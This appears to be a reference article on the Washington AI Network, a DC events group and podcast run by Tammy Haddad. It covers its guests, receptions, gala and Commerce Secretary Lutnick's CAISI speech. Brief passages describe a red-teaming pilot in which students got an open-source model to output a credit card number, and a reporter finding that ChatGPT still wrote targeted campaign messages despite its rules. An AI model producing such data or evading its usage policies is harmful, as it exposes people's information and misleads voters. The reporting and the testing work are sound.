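# The Washington AI Network

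## Tammy Haddad and the founding of the network

The Washington AI Network is a membership and events organisation in Washington, DC. Tammy Haddad, a former cable television producer who now runs the media and events company Haddad Media, launched it in July 2023. The network invites members of Congress and their staff, federal officials, company executives, diplomats and journalists to receptions, lunches and a yearly black-tie gala on artificial intelligence (AI). It also releases a podcast that Haddad hosts. Its main activity is bringing people together, rather than lobbying or publishing research. Haddad Media and the network itself wrote much of the public record on these activities, and there is less independent reporting, so the source of each claim matters.

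### From cable news to convening

The fullest independent account of Haddad's career is The New Republic's *Queen of Suck-Up City*, which Mark Leibovich of the New York Times Magazine adapted from his 2013 book *This Town*. Haddad grew up in Pittsburgh, the daughter of a gas-station owner. She helped create the interview programme *Larry King Live*, produced it for many years, and later produced Chris Matthews's political talk show *Hardball* until 2007. The Washington AI Network's biography of her adds that she was vice president and political director of the cable channel MSNBC and won two Peabody Awards. Dog Tag Inc., a charity of which she is a director, repeats that text word for word in its profile *Tammy Haddad*, so the profile does not independently confirm the MSNBC title.

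After *Hardball*, Haddad turned to consulting, where she could use a talk-show producer's skill at knowing who matters that week and persuading them to appear. Leibovich lists Politico, Newsweek, Bloomberg, The Washington Post and HBO among Haddad's consulting clients and says her work included video production and event planning. WHC Insider, a website about Washington and its press corps that Haddad co-founded and edits, describes Haddad Media as a production and consulting company and names Google as another client. She has also consulted on television series, including *Veep* and *Succession*, according to the White House Historical Association's *Tammy Haddad*.

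Haddad's best-known event before the network was a garden brunch on the Saturday of the White House Correspondents' Association dinner, the press corps' annual banquet. She first held it in her backyard in 1993, according to WHC Insider (2024). When the Washingtonian (2007) covered the party, it was still at her home, with six co-hosts and guests including a retired general and the actress Kerry Washington. It later moved to a Georgetown mansion that had belonged to Katharine Graham, the publisher of The Washington Post, and reached its 33rd year in 2026, as The Georgetown Dish's *A Garden Affair* reported.

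AI executives have since joined the guest list. Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and Google, co-hosted the brunch in 2024. The guests named in WHC Insider's *AI Leaders Attend the Annual White House Correspondents’ Dinner Weekend* (2024) included OpenAI's Brad Lightcap, the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Don Beyer, a co-chair of the House AI Caucus.

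Leibovich gives examples from the Obama years of what Haddad did for the people who paid her. She arranged the bookings for Politico's ten-week series of video interviews with administration officials. She also used her White House contacts to help Newsweek secure an interview with the president, which it had sought for months. Leibovich argues that earlier Washington hostesses entertained on behalf of their own newspapers or political causes, whereas Haddad often acted for paying clients. One of the president's senior aides described her to Leibovich as an "access peddler". In an interview for On the Media's *This Town*, Leibovich said that media organisations paid her well for hosting events, producing video and "putting people together".

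Leibovich's portrait of Haddad is satirical, and he went to the parties he mocks. It also predates the AI network by a decade, so it is evidence about her line of work, not about what the network does now. BuzzFeed News later reported that Leibovich had become unwelcome at a Bloomberg and Vanity Fair party because of what he had written about Haddad. She dismissed the claim sarcastically, saying, "I have all the power. I run Washington."

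The network holds many of its events at the House at 1229, a building near Dupont Circle that is about 140 years old and was once home to Theodore Roosevelt, according to a Politico article excerpted on the Washington AI Network's *Media* page. Press coverage often takes the form of a "spotted" list of people seen at a party, published in Politico's morning newsletter, Playbook. WHC Insider (2025) reprinted one list that named more than 30 people at a "winter speakeasy" that Meta presented at the house in December 2025. They included the CNN anchor Kaitlan Collins and several other journalists. Such lists show who came and give others a reason to accept the next invitation, but they don't report what anyone discussed.

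### Washington in July 2023

Haddad started the network when many people in Washington wanted to know who would write the rules for AI. ChatGPT had been out for eight months, and Congress had passed no statute regulating the technology. On July 21, the day after the network's first event, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including testing their systems before release. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was planning nine "AI Insight Forums", closed-door meetings between senators and outside experts. The first took place on September 13, according to the law firm Mintz (2023).

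In announcing the podcast's debut, the Washington AI Network (2023) quoted Haddad as wanting "an important and open dialogue" on subjects from national security and privacy to jobs, and on whether people should trust AI at all, but she proposed no policy of her own.

### The Summer Download

The network held its first event, "AI Summer Download", at the House at 1229 on Thursday, July 20, 2023. That date appears at the top of the network's transcript, *AI Summer Download* (2023), and in the podcast announcement. The network's launch notice gives only "Thursday evening". The episode page, *AI Summer Download feat. Victoria Espinel and Kellee Wicker* (2023), is dated August 4, when the recording was released.

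About 50 invited guests attended, including Tim Ryder from Schumer's office and Liz Johnson, chief of staff to Senator Mitt Romney. Others came from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, YouTube, General Motors and the British Embassy, whose deputy chief of mission, James Roscoe, spoke about regulation in the United Kingdom.

Haddad interviewed two guests, Victoria Espinel and Kellee Wicker. Espinel was president and chief executive of BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association for business software companies. She also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a panel of outside experts advising the US president. Wicker directed the science and technology programme at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

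Espinel advised governments to be selective about which AI risks they address. Anyone can list 25 or 100 risks, she said, but a government that pursues all of them will get nothing done. She said governments should choose risks that are both serious and possible to address, such as bias and discrimination. They should also write rules that will still apply in five or ten years, and promote beneficial uses of AI as well as restrain harmful ones.

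She was more urgent about international cooperation. She thought public attention to ChatGPT had given governments six to twelve months to agree on a harmonised, though perhaps not identical, approach. She did not think 193 countries could move together, but she believed that a smaller group could, and that it would act as a counterweight to China. Her NAIAC working group wanted other governments to adopt the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary set of practices for companies that build or use AI. The day before, the group had finalised a recommendation that governments include emerging economies in their AI summits.

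Wicker spent much of her time on red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before release. The Wilson Center belonged to a coalition preparing a public exercise for 3,500 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, that August. In a pilot that had just taken place at Howard University, 25 students made about 1,000 attacks on an open-source model in an hour. The winning attack got the model to produce a credit card number, which it may have invented. Wicker took the pilot as support for her view that testers from different backgrounds find different faults, but the evidence is thin because she mentioned no comparison with conventional testers. She also predicted that the White House was about to back mandatory red teaming. The next day's commitments covered testing but were voluntary.

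Haddad raised licensing because OpenAI had talked about government licences for AI systems that day, and the two speakers disagreed. Espinel doubted that licences were the most efficient form of regulation. Wicker thought they made sense for the most powerful general-purpose models, partly because government already understood licensing. She disputed the usual objection that licensing protects established companies by shutting out small ones. The cost of computing power and data already kept small companies from building such models, she said, and most future products would be small, specialised systems that a licence for large models would not cover.

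Karyn Smith, a technology executive in the audience, noted that the United States still had no federal privacy law, years after Europe had passed one, and asked why AI would be different. Espinel replied that privacy legislation had never had the momentum that AI legislation had, and warned again that this momentum would fade within a year. Wicker agreed that there was an opening but was not sure Congress would use it. She said AI was not yet a partisan issue, partly because Congress was avoiding the questions that would make it one, such as bias. Speaking for herself and perhaps not for the Wilson Center, she preferred that Congress give existing agencies clear authority over AI instead of creating a new agency and moving on.

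Wicker's doubt about Congress held up better. The following June, an Associated Press story in the Texarkana Gazette (2024) reported that lawmakers had still passed no bill regulating AI. Espinel, however, had expected regulation from Congress, the administration or the states without saying which, and she thought the European Commission would act whatever Washington did. She was unsure whether the United States would take part in the discussion about regulation.

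Johnson noted that legislation was months away at best and asked what companies should do in the meantime. Espinel wanted obligations for companies that develop AI and for those that use it in consequential decisions, with repeated testing and a quick way to stop or correct a system that produces bad results. BSA had published a framework of about 50 pages on how to do this. Wicker suggested the NIST framework, and Espinel agreed at once. This suited industry because the framework was voluntary, although Wicker noted that some senators wanted to make it compulsory for government vendors.

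They differed on China more in emphasis than in substance. Alexandra Veitch, who led public policy at YouTube, asked how to keep AI a tool for liberal democracies. Espinel again raised her group of cooperating countries. Wicker worried about turning away Chinese researchers, many of whom study at American universities and then stay. She argued that the United States would lose their talent and the same work would go back to China.

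The transcript also shows Haddad introducing audience members to one another. She called on them by name and had them stand and explain what they did. Miriam Vogel, the chair of NAIAC, described EqualAI, the nonprofit she ran, and Teresa Carlson, a former Amazon and Microsoft executive, talked about educating Congress on cloud computing. Haddad closed by asking for ideas and for co-hosts, an arrangement she had used at the brunch for years.

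### Politico's account in 2024

Nine months later Politico published "AI crashes Washington's biggest party weekend", an article about the correspondents' dinner. The network reprints its opening. A week before the brunch, the reporter found Haddad working through guest lists and trying to get a pair of Meta smart glasses to play Beyoncé. Politico described her as "skilled at placing herself at the center of the conversations that grip Washington" and wrote that, through the network and the podcast, she had become the "social fixer" for embassy staff, executives and other influential people who wanted to get close to AI. Haddad joked that she now signed her name "T-AI-M-M-Y". She also appeared on Politico's technology podcast, in an episode released on April 26, the Friday of the dinner weekend (POLITICO, 2024).

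"Social fixer" and "access peddler" describe much the same service, though the first is kinder. The network chose which part of the article to reprint, and Politico had been one of Haddad's clients in the Obama years. The article is still useful evidence that, within a year, a specialist political newsroom treated her as a way into AI circles in Washington, but it does not show that any introduction she made affected a policy.

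### Self-description and legal form

The network has changed how it describes itself. At launch it was a bipartisan forum to foster "collaboration, knowledge sharing, and responsible development and deployment" of AI, and its Washington AI Network podcast listing used nearly the same words in spring 2024. The present biography page keeps "bipartisan forum" and adds the media to the groups taking part, but it no longer lists responsible development among the network's aims, which are now "partnerships, activations, and actionable initiatives". (In marketing, an activation is an event that lets people try a brand or product.) In a June 2026 press release, the Washington AI Network (2026) gave its focus as education, dialogue and progress on AI "innovation and governance". The Washington AI Network's *Membership* page offers invitation-only events that connect members with "the decision-makers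 driving federal AI policy", so the network now openly sells access as well as conversation. These descriptions are promotional and may reveal little about how the events themselves have changed.

The Washington AI Network does not state its legal form in its descriptions of itself or on its membership page, and its homepage footer has only a copyright line in the network's name. It could be a company, a nonprofit or a name under which Haddad Media does business.

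The network's working tie to Haddad Media is much clearer. Haddad told the first audience that "we at Haddad Media put it together", and the company produces the podcast. The June 2026 release describes the network as "powered by Haddad Media", and the copy that the Washington AI Network (2026) distributed through PR Newswire lists the company as its author. These sources do not show who owns the network or whether the two keep separate accounts. Whether the network is a nonprofit or part of a private company affects what the public can learn about its finances, because most tax-exempt nonprofits in the United States must file annual financial returns that anyone can read, and private companies do not have to.

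## The podcast: format, guests and subjects

The podcast, *Washington AI Network with Tammy Haddad*, is the part of the network that anyone can follow without an invitation. In the Washington AI Network's episode list, the numbered episodes run from the launch conversation to number 75, an interview with two NVIDIA engineers released on May 21, 2026. In August the network released an interview with Roland Busch, the chief executive of the German industrial company Siemens, bringing the total to at least 76. The network has since reported other talks on its website, but it isn't always clear whether they are podcast episodes.

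### How an episode is made

Haddad usually interviews one or two guests. Some episodes are one-to-one conversations, but the network records many live at its own gatherings, according to its podcast page. In March 2024, for example, members questioned the technology journalist Kara Swisher at the House at 1229. Haddad has also interviewed two FBI officials at the bureau's headquarters. At conferences she often combines several short interviews into one episode, as she did at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 and at events run by the AI chipmaker NVIDIA.

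Some episodes come from other organisations' events. The August 24, 2024 episode was recorded at the Washington launch reception of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with severe risks from AI, where CNN anchor Pamela Brown asked the questions. Sumi Somaskanda of the BBC has stood in for Haddad at least twice, interviewing Busch and the chief executive of Booking Holdings, a travel company.

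Up to May 2026, a new episode came out about every two weeks on average, with occasional gaps of six weeks. The first 43 episodes averaged 37 minutes, according to the directory Podcast Addict, and the 25 released from May 2025 to May 2026 averaged about 30. The shortest, at ten minutes, consists of highlights from a speech by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and an exchange with Haddad. The longest, at almost 65 minutes, is a discussion of election security with Jen Easterly, then head of the federal cybersecurity agency, and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger.

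The directory CastFox estimates that the podcast has between 1,001 and 10,000 listeners per episode, but this estimate is rough and relies partly on CastFox's own model. According to the network, the podcast won the Communicator Award of Excellence in Science & Technology, the competition's highest honour, in 2025 and 2026. The 2026 award went to an episode made in partnership with Johns Hopkins University about the US Tech Force, a programme to bring technologists into government.

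### Who has appeared

The count below covers 73 of the first 75 episodes; episodes 23 and 25, both from the summer of 2024, are missing. It combines the Washington AI Network's list of episodes 1 to 22 on Audioboom, which hosts the podcast, with a separate page for episode 24 and the later list for 26 to 75. Episodes 73 to 75 have titles but no summaries. Each episode counts once for every type of guest it included, so the columns total more than the number of episodes. Guests are classified by their main job at the time, and authors with no other current post are classified as authors. The count excludes people who only gave opening remarks or appeared in clips from a stage.

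| Type of guest | Episodes 1–25 (23 known), Aug 2023–Jul 2024 | Episodes 26–50, Aug 2024–Apr 2025 | Episodes 51–75, May 2025–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Company executive, engineer or investor | 3 | 8 | 17 | 28 |
| Nonprofit, research institute or university | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Executive-branch official | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| Journalist or author | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Member of Congress | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
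| Foreign official | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Trade association | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Company guests appeared in 3 of the first 23 known episodes and in 17 of the last 25. The change of administration in January 2025 may explain part of the increase, but the number of company guests had already begun to rise in autumn 2024. No member of Congress has been a listed guest since Senator Mike Rounds and Representative Zach Nunn in March 2025.

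Federal officials kept appearing at about the same rate, but the kinds of jobs they held changed. In 2024 they included the chief AI adviser at NIST, the White House special adviser on AI, and Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that tested AI models. From May 2025 they included the technology chiefs of the Army, the Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs, who work mainly on bringing AI into use.

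Several guests have returned. Miriam Vogel of EqualAI and Teresa Carlson, who both spoke from the audience at the first event, have each appeared in three episodes. So have the Axios reporter Ina Fried and Arun Gupta, the chief executive of the NobleReach Foundation, which helps bring technologists into public service. Guests are also often invited because they have written a book, and ten episodes mention the guest's book in the title or summary.

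Guests from the large AI developers include Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, appeared in 2024, and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, and chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, appeared in 2026. Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, joined a panel on the first anniversary of the White House's voluntary commitments, described in the Washington AI Network's *Rep. Don Beyer, David Zapolsky, Dr. Seth Center, and Rebecca Finlay* (2024). NVIDIA, which also develops models, has had staff in seven episodes, more than any other company.

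OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have not sent a guest to any of the 73 episodes. Neither has Microsoft, although an executive from its subsidiary LinkedIn has appeared. The Paris summit episode includes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but only speaking from the summit stage. Listeners have heard about two of the leading developers mostly from officials, authors and reporters. For example, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan talked about the administration's conversations with Anthropic, according to the Washington AI Network's *Ben Buchanan, White House Special Advisor for AI* (2024).

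### From rules to products

Titles and summaries also show a shift away from rules and governance. Of the first 23 known episodes, 11 were mainly about legislation, voluntary commitments, government summits or the bodies that advise on AI and set standards for it. Only two of the last 25 were mainly about rules or governance. In one, the former Meta executive Nick Clegg called for American leadership on AI guardrails, and in the other Vogel discussed her book on governing AI. Some episodes are hard to classify, but reclassifying two or three would not remove the difference.

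Defence was the main subject of four episodes in the first group and four in the last, so it did not grow in the same way. The first four included interviews with the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. Discussion of rules gave way mostly to chips, robots, consumer products and the use of AI at work.

In an early interview in February 2024, Linda Moore, the head of the technology lobby TechNet, called the European Union's AI Act broad and in some ways "very vague", according to the Washington AI Network's *TechNet CEO Linda Moore on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She also complained that American states were passing conflicting privacy laws while Congress moved slowly. She wanted a single national policy.

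The Washington AI Network's *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI’s Physical Foundation* (2026) reports Busch's argument that chatbots are unsuitable for a production line because their answers vary, while a factory needs the same result every time. He described a Siemens agent that programs a robot to weld a car door from a simple prompt. The agent finds the design documents, writes the control code and corrects it until it works. He said more than 100 customers were using it. Busch also argued that manufacturing could return to the United States only with more automation, and that this would produce different jobs rather than fewer. In the network's account, he based that last claim on a general expectation of higher-value work and gave no employment figures.

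Not every episode was friendly to industry. In January 2025 Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned in his interview about "intrusive surveillance" by large technology companies. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg criticised the bureau on the same day.

### Haddad as an interviewer

Haddad is at her most persistent in the transcript of episode 3 (The Washington AI Network, 2023), in which she interviews Cat Zakrzewski, a technology policy reporter at The Washington Post, where the two had worked together. They spoke on September 5, 2023, about a week before the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums. Zakrzewski gave three reasons why chief executives who usually avoided Congress were coming to the forum. They had learned from their failure to engage with Washington over social media, they hoped for lighter rules than Europe's, and some were afraid of what they were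 building.

Haddad pressed Zakrzewski on who would regulate AI, citing a survey of computer scientists in which 37% favoured a new federal agency, 16% favoured Congress and 14% thought AI could not be regulated. Zakrzewski replied that existing agencies were already acting, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. She said that OpenAI and Microsoft supported a new agency, but that some civil society groups feared the industry would capture it.

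When Zakrzewski said competition with China was the subject that united the parties, Haddad asked what that meant "operationally". Zakrzewski answered that companies could use China to argue against strict rules, since any new requirement might slow American firms. Haddad also questioned whether executives concerned with dividends and quarterly earnings would work on society's problems, and noted that many of them had laid off thousands of workers.

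The discussion of elections was the most specific. OpenAI had banned the use of ChatGPT in political campaigns, then replaced the ban with a list of risky uses, such as messages aimed at narrow groups of voters. Zakrzewski had tested the new rules by asking ChatGPT for such messages, and it still wrote them for every candidate she named. Haddad concluded that the country was entering an election year with new technology and no additional regulation.

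The programme also interviewed legislators, a more direct source on what Congress might do. On February 2, 2024 it released a joint interview with two Californian members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte, vice chair of the House AI Caucus, and the Democrat Kevin Mullin. According to the Washington AI Network's headline, they discussed deepfakes, copyright infringement and the need for legislation. Haddad later asked another guest about Obernolte's idea that perhaps people should mark what is authentic instead of what AI has generated.

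That guest was Ylli Bajraktari, head of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a group working on technology and national security. In the Washington AI Network (2024) transcript, he argues that the first country to master AI will gain a lasting strategic advantage and that the Pentagon should be ready to fight with it by 2025. By ready, he means that AI should work in the background, like electricity, without new struggles over buying software or hiring people. On the battlefield, he wants to combine better software, large numbers of cheap networked drones, and teams of soldiers and machines.

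Haddad asked good practical questions about TikTok. Bajraktari wanted the app banned or sold because a rival power controlled it and because China blocks American platforms. Since he doubted China would give up the algorithm, she asked why the former Treasury secretary Steven Mnuchin thought he could buy the app. She also asked how users could be sure of a clean break from the old owner, and raised the power Elon Musk had gained in the war in Ukraine through Starlink, his satellite internet service.

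Haddad was less demanding on the military use of AI. Bajraktari predicted that AI would assist people for about three years, and that the systems would then "probably be in the lead" while humans set priorities in the background. She asked only whether this would make the military safer, and he replied "100 percent". She did not ask what would happen if the systems made a mistake, or how a commander could stop them. Later she asked who should be held accountable for a harmful deepfake, but moved on to SCSP's forthcoming AI Expo before he could answer. He invited her to podcast from the expo, and she interviewed Schumer there in May.

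She also left factual errors uncorrected. Bajraktari said ChatGPT was released in November 2021, a year too early, and Haddad later said it had come out two years before, though only about sixteen months had passed. Both transcripts come from the podcast's first eight months, so they are weak evidence of how she has interviewed recently.

More recent guests have often described what they want from industry. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, spoke at the House at 1229 on August 12, 2025, in the first of a series called CTO Sessions. According to WHC Insider's *Army CTO Alex Miller Challenges Industry* (2025), the organiser's own account, Miller said the Army would adapt commercial AI models to its needs instead of building competitors to them. He valued GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, more for its efficiency than for any gain in intelligence, because he wanted language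 models to run on soldiers' glasses, phones and vehicles.

Miller compared drones in Europe to flying roadside bombs and wanted AI to detect and identify them in time to respond. To speed up purchasing, the Army had cut its requirements for a new command system to about three pages, then spent a year letting soldiers try the technology. According to the podcast's summary, the discussion keeps "ethics at the core", but none of the remarks quoted in the organiser's account is about ethics.

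In March 2026 Haddad interviewed Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, and Sanjay Poonen, the chief executive of the data security company Cohesity. They discussed President Trump's cyber strategy, an executive order on cybercrime and the role of private companies in protecting critical infrastructure. The interview included no independent critic of Cairncross or Cohesity. Poonen had been the sole guest on an episode four months earlier, in which he introduced a Cohesity AI product and argued that agencies must secure their data before using AI.

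### Catastrophic risk on the programme

None of the 73 episode titles mentions human extinction or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Two episodes from the summer of 2024 come closest to making catastrophic risk their main subject. In one, a Homeland Security official discussed how AI might affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In the other, recorded at the Center for AI Safety reception, Senator Brian Schatz discussed government oversight with the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, and one of its board members, Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. Kelly's interview that August also covered the misuse and testing of AI models. None of the summaries from May 2025 onwards mentions catastrophic risk.

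The summaries leave out some of what guests say. In December 2024 Sean Patrick Maloney, then the US ambassador to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, raised the fear of AI taking over the world or of automated systems that humans cannot stop. He said such concerns were "actually real", WHC Insider reported. The podcast's summary of the episode omits this, and the longer account moves on to digital literacy in schools.

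Similarly, when Zakrzewski said in her 2023 interview that some executives feared their own technology, Haddad answered, "Fear from a tech CEO…Hmm", and asked whether reporters could attend the forum. Haddad did not ask what the executives were afraid of. Severe risk has thus come up on the programme from time to time, but mostly in passing, during conversations about other subjects.

By mid-November 2026, the Washington AI Network's home page carried a warning from the journalist Kevin Roose that AI "Is Moving Faster Than Government Can Keep Up". The page does not identify the item as a podcast episode. Roose, a former New York Times columnist who now writes for The Atlantic, wrote *The AGI Chronicles*, about the race to build artificial superintelligence. Zakrzewski had raised much the same problem three years earlier, when she told Haddad that other countries were moving faster than Congress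 and that it was an open question whether it could pass anything significant.

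## Receptions, lunches and the AI Honors gala

Many of the podcast's live episodes began as evening events at the House at 1229, where guests had a drink, heard Haddad interview someone and stayed to talk. The organiser's write-ups usually include a few quotations and a long guest list.

### Drinks and breakfasts

One of the network's first formats was "Cocktails & Conversation". On October 17, 2023, shortly before a round of NAIAC meetings, Haddad interviewed Shane Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Tews wanted more attention to education and retraining. WHC Insider named White House and Senate staff, several European diplomats and Chan Park of OpenAI among the guests.

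The speaker on December 4 was Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and other imagery. He said his analysts now rate important pictures from social media and the press on a scale from one (invalid) to five (valid). He also hoped AI would double-check the work of tired analysts. Washington Post reporter Bob Woodward asked a question. The network released the recording three days later.

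A Haippy Hour is more of a party. The one on May 1, 2024 honoured the members of NAIAC and was co-hosted by the committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, with Haddad and Arun Gupta of the NobleReach Foundation, according to WHC Insider's *National AI Advisory Committee Celebrated at Washington AI Network’s Haippy Hour* (2024). Haddad toasted the members as public servants. Vogel thanked them and acknowledged three former US chief technology officers who attended, Aneesh Chopra, Megan Smith and Michael Kratsios. Gupta described his foundation's new scholars programme. Staff from Amazon Web Services, Meta and Booking Holdings mixed with NIST's chief AI adviser, Elham Tabassi, and an aide to Senator Bill Cassidy. The organiser's account includes none of NAIAC's recommendations, so the event was probably more a thank-you party than a policy discussion, though it let companies meet the president's advisers.

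The network's breakfasts are smaller. In June 2024 the Washington AI Network (2024) reported on one for Madhumita Murgia, the first AI editor of the Financial Times. Haddad's co-host was Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety. Murgia's book *Code Dependent* is about the present harm technology does to marginalised people, whereas the centre is most concerned with catastrophic risks. She argued that technology companies cannot be the only voices in governing AI because they are out to make a profit, and that people who understand health care, education and social work should also take part. She also wanted clear labels that tell people whether they are dealing with AI or a human, which she thought would do much to restore trust.

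Murgia's small audience included Tabassi, two senior advisers to the commerce secretary, and the chiefs of staff to Senators Brian Schatz, Mitt Romney and Mark Warner.

The network held two events on July 11, 2024, during the NATO summit in Washington. One was a breakfast featuring Ben Brake, a German official responsible for digital and data policy. He stressed international dialogue, according to WHC Insider's *Archives for July 2024* (2024).

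The other event marked the first anniversary of the White House's voluntary commitments, ten days early. Haddad interviewed Amazon's David Zapolsky, who described the company's work on secure AI and praised frameworks that connect industry, government and researchers. A panel followed with Representative Don Beyer, Seth Center of the State Department and Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance with companies and civil society groups.

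President Biden said when he announced the commitments that the seven companies would implement them immediately (White House, 2023). The Washington AI Network (2024) reported that the anniversary panel saw "significant progress", but did not name any commitment that Amazon or any other company had met or missed.

The guest lists overlap a good deal. Liz Johnson, Romney's chief of staff, came to the launch, the first TGAIFriday Lunch, Murgia's breakfast and the anniversary event. Krovi attended at least five events between October 2023 and July 2024, and Tabassi came to three in about ten weeks. Regular guests can get to know one another, which is much of what the network offers, but the lists don't show whether anything resulted from these meetings.

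### Events with a corporate partner

Meta presented the first TGAIFriday Lunch on April 26, 2024, and filled three floors of the House at 1229 with demonstrations, according to the Washington AI Network (2024). Guests tried on virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. Meta also showed a model that cuts any object out of a picture with one click, according to WHC Insider's *Washington AI Network Hosts Inaugural TGAIFriday Lunch, Presented by Meta* (2024).

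The Hill sent a reporter, and the Washington AI Network reprints part of the article. Meta's robot dog, Spotty, moved a toy penguin from one table to another and got around an employee who blocked its way. Guests then sat down to hear Haddad interview Meta's Joelle Pineau. The interview became episode 16 of the podcast.

The guests included Isabel Guzman, head of the Small Business Administration, Schumer's policy director, White House science staff, and reporters from The Washington Post, CNN, Axios and Politico. The network wrote that everyone "received a pair" of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses, while WHC Insider mentioned only that guests could try them. Neither account makes clear whether the guests kept the glasses. If they did, Meta was giving its products to officials, Senate aides and journalists whose work might involve the company.

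The second lunch, in 2025, introduced Space Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model for use on the International Space Station. Three employees of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, one with the title "Space Llama Engineer", received a prize at the network's gala that June.

Meta also took part in an evening on July 8, 2024, about open-source AI, meaning models that their developers let other people download and alter. The network partnered with the AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 companies, universities and other organisations that supports open-source AI. The speakers were Polina Zvyagina of Meta, Daniela Combe of IBM, Annie Hartley of Yale and Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, which works to widen participation in AI.

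The Georgetowner's *Washington AI Network Hosts Meta’s Polina Zvyagina, Others* (2024) is an independent and partly critical account of the evening. Its writer was most impressed by Hartley, who was working with students on a medical AI system for regions with few doctors or nurses. Doctors correct the system's answers, developers adapt it to a particular hospital or region, and the local medical group then owns it. Hartley said such systems need randomised controlled trials in the places where people will use them. She also explained "unlearning", in which developers weaken a biased association between two words by changing the numbers that connect them inside the model. This is difficult because a large model usually spreads an association over many numbers that also serve other purposes.

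Carson warned that most people have no part in creating AI models, which leads to bias and misidentification. Zvyagina spoke about connections between people, but The Georgetowner's writer got "no real answer" about companies that use those connections to sell advertising. The Georgetowner also reported that, before the talks, the IBM representative would not discuss the use of open-source models to make sexual images of children and left the room when asked. This is one writer's account of a private exchange, and the article sometimes confuses open-source AI with the company OpenAI. The account is still valuable because the organiser's write-ups rarely include awkward questions.

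A year later, on July 9, 2025, the partner was the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. Haddad interviewed executives from three companies the firm had invested in. Evan Beard of Standard Bots, which makes robotic arms, said that quotes for parts were ten times higher in the United States than in China. According to WHC Insider, the guests included the US treasurer, the Federal Trade Commission's chief technology officer and staff from the Defense Department and NIST. The event let the firm present its companies to officials who might buy from them or help write the rules for them.

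### The AI Honors and their recipients

The network's largest event is the AI Honors, a black-tie gala at the Waldorf Astoria in Washington. The first took place on June 3, 2025, during the week of SCSP's AI+ Expo. The Washington AI Network put the audience at 300, and The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI* put it at more than 300. CNN's Sara Sidner hosted, and an AI-generated Alexander Hamilton presented one of the awards. The second gala took place on June 3, 2026, and the Washington AI Network (2026) counted more than 400 guests.

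| Year | Recipient | Award |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Senator Todd Young | AI Impact in Governance |
| 2025 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu | Bipartisan Leadership on AI |
| 2025 | Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Guardian of America |
| 2025 | Jack Hidary, chief executive of the technology company SandboxAQ | AI Visionary |
| 2025 | Patricia Falcone, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Public Science |
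| 2025 | Father Paolo Benanti, Vatican adviser on AI ethics | Ethics in Artificial Intelligence |
| 2025 | Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP | American Competitiveness |
| 2025 | Joanna Guy, Zane Price and Don Polaski, Booz Allen Hamilton | Space Innovation |
| 2026 | Senators Mark Warner and Mike Rounds | Bipartisan Leadership on AI |
| 2026 | Kevin O'Leary, investor and *Shark Tank* judge | AI Global Ambassador |
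| 2026 | Chris Malachowsky, co-founder of NVIDIA | Founder's Education Accelerator |
| 2026 | Michele Jawando, chief executive of the Omidyar Network | Civic Technology Leadership |
| 2026 | Major General Patrick Ellis, 4th Infantry Division | AI Leadership |
| 2026 | Katherine Yelick, national laboratory scientist | Public Science |

Whitworth, Obernolte, Bajraktari and Rounds had all been guests on the network's podcast before they received their awards. The network's reports on the two evenings mention no jury or selection criteria, so the awards are weak evidence of how the recipients compare with others in the field.

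### Lutnick's speech and CAISI

After the awards in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the US AI Safety Institute. The Georgetown Dish reported that he called AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model" and said that standards were what the Commerce Department did best. He said companies could go to CAISI voluntarily to find out whether anyone had checked a model and whether it was safe. Deadline quoted him as saying, "We're not going to regulate it."

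Lutnick also invited allied countries to invest in American data centres, which The New York Times described as a reversal of Biden-era restrictions. Only approved operators could run the centres, and only American companies could run the associated cloud services. The Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes him asking "the people in this room" to help bring about the building programme, which would need millions of newly trained electricians, cooling technicians and robot technicians.

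The renaming changed the institute's stated priorities more than its basic work. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluate their models. It would focus on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine rival countries' AI systems for hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The old institute had no power to regulate companies either, so Lutnick's promise removed no legal requirement.

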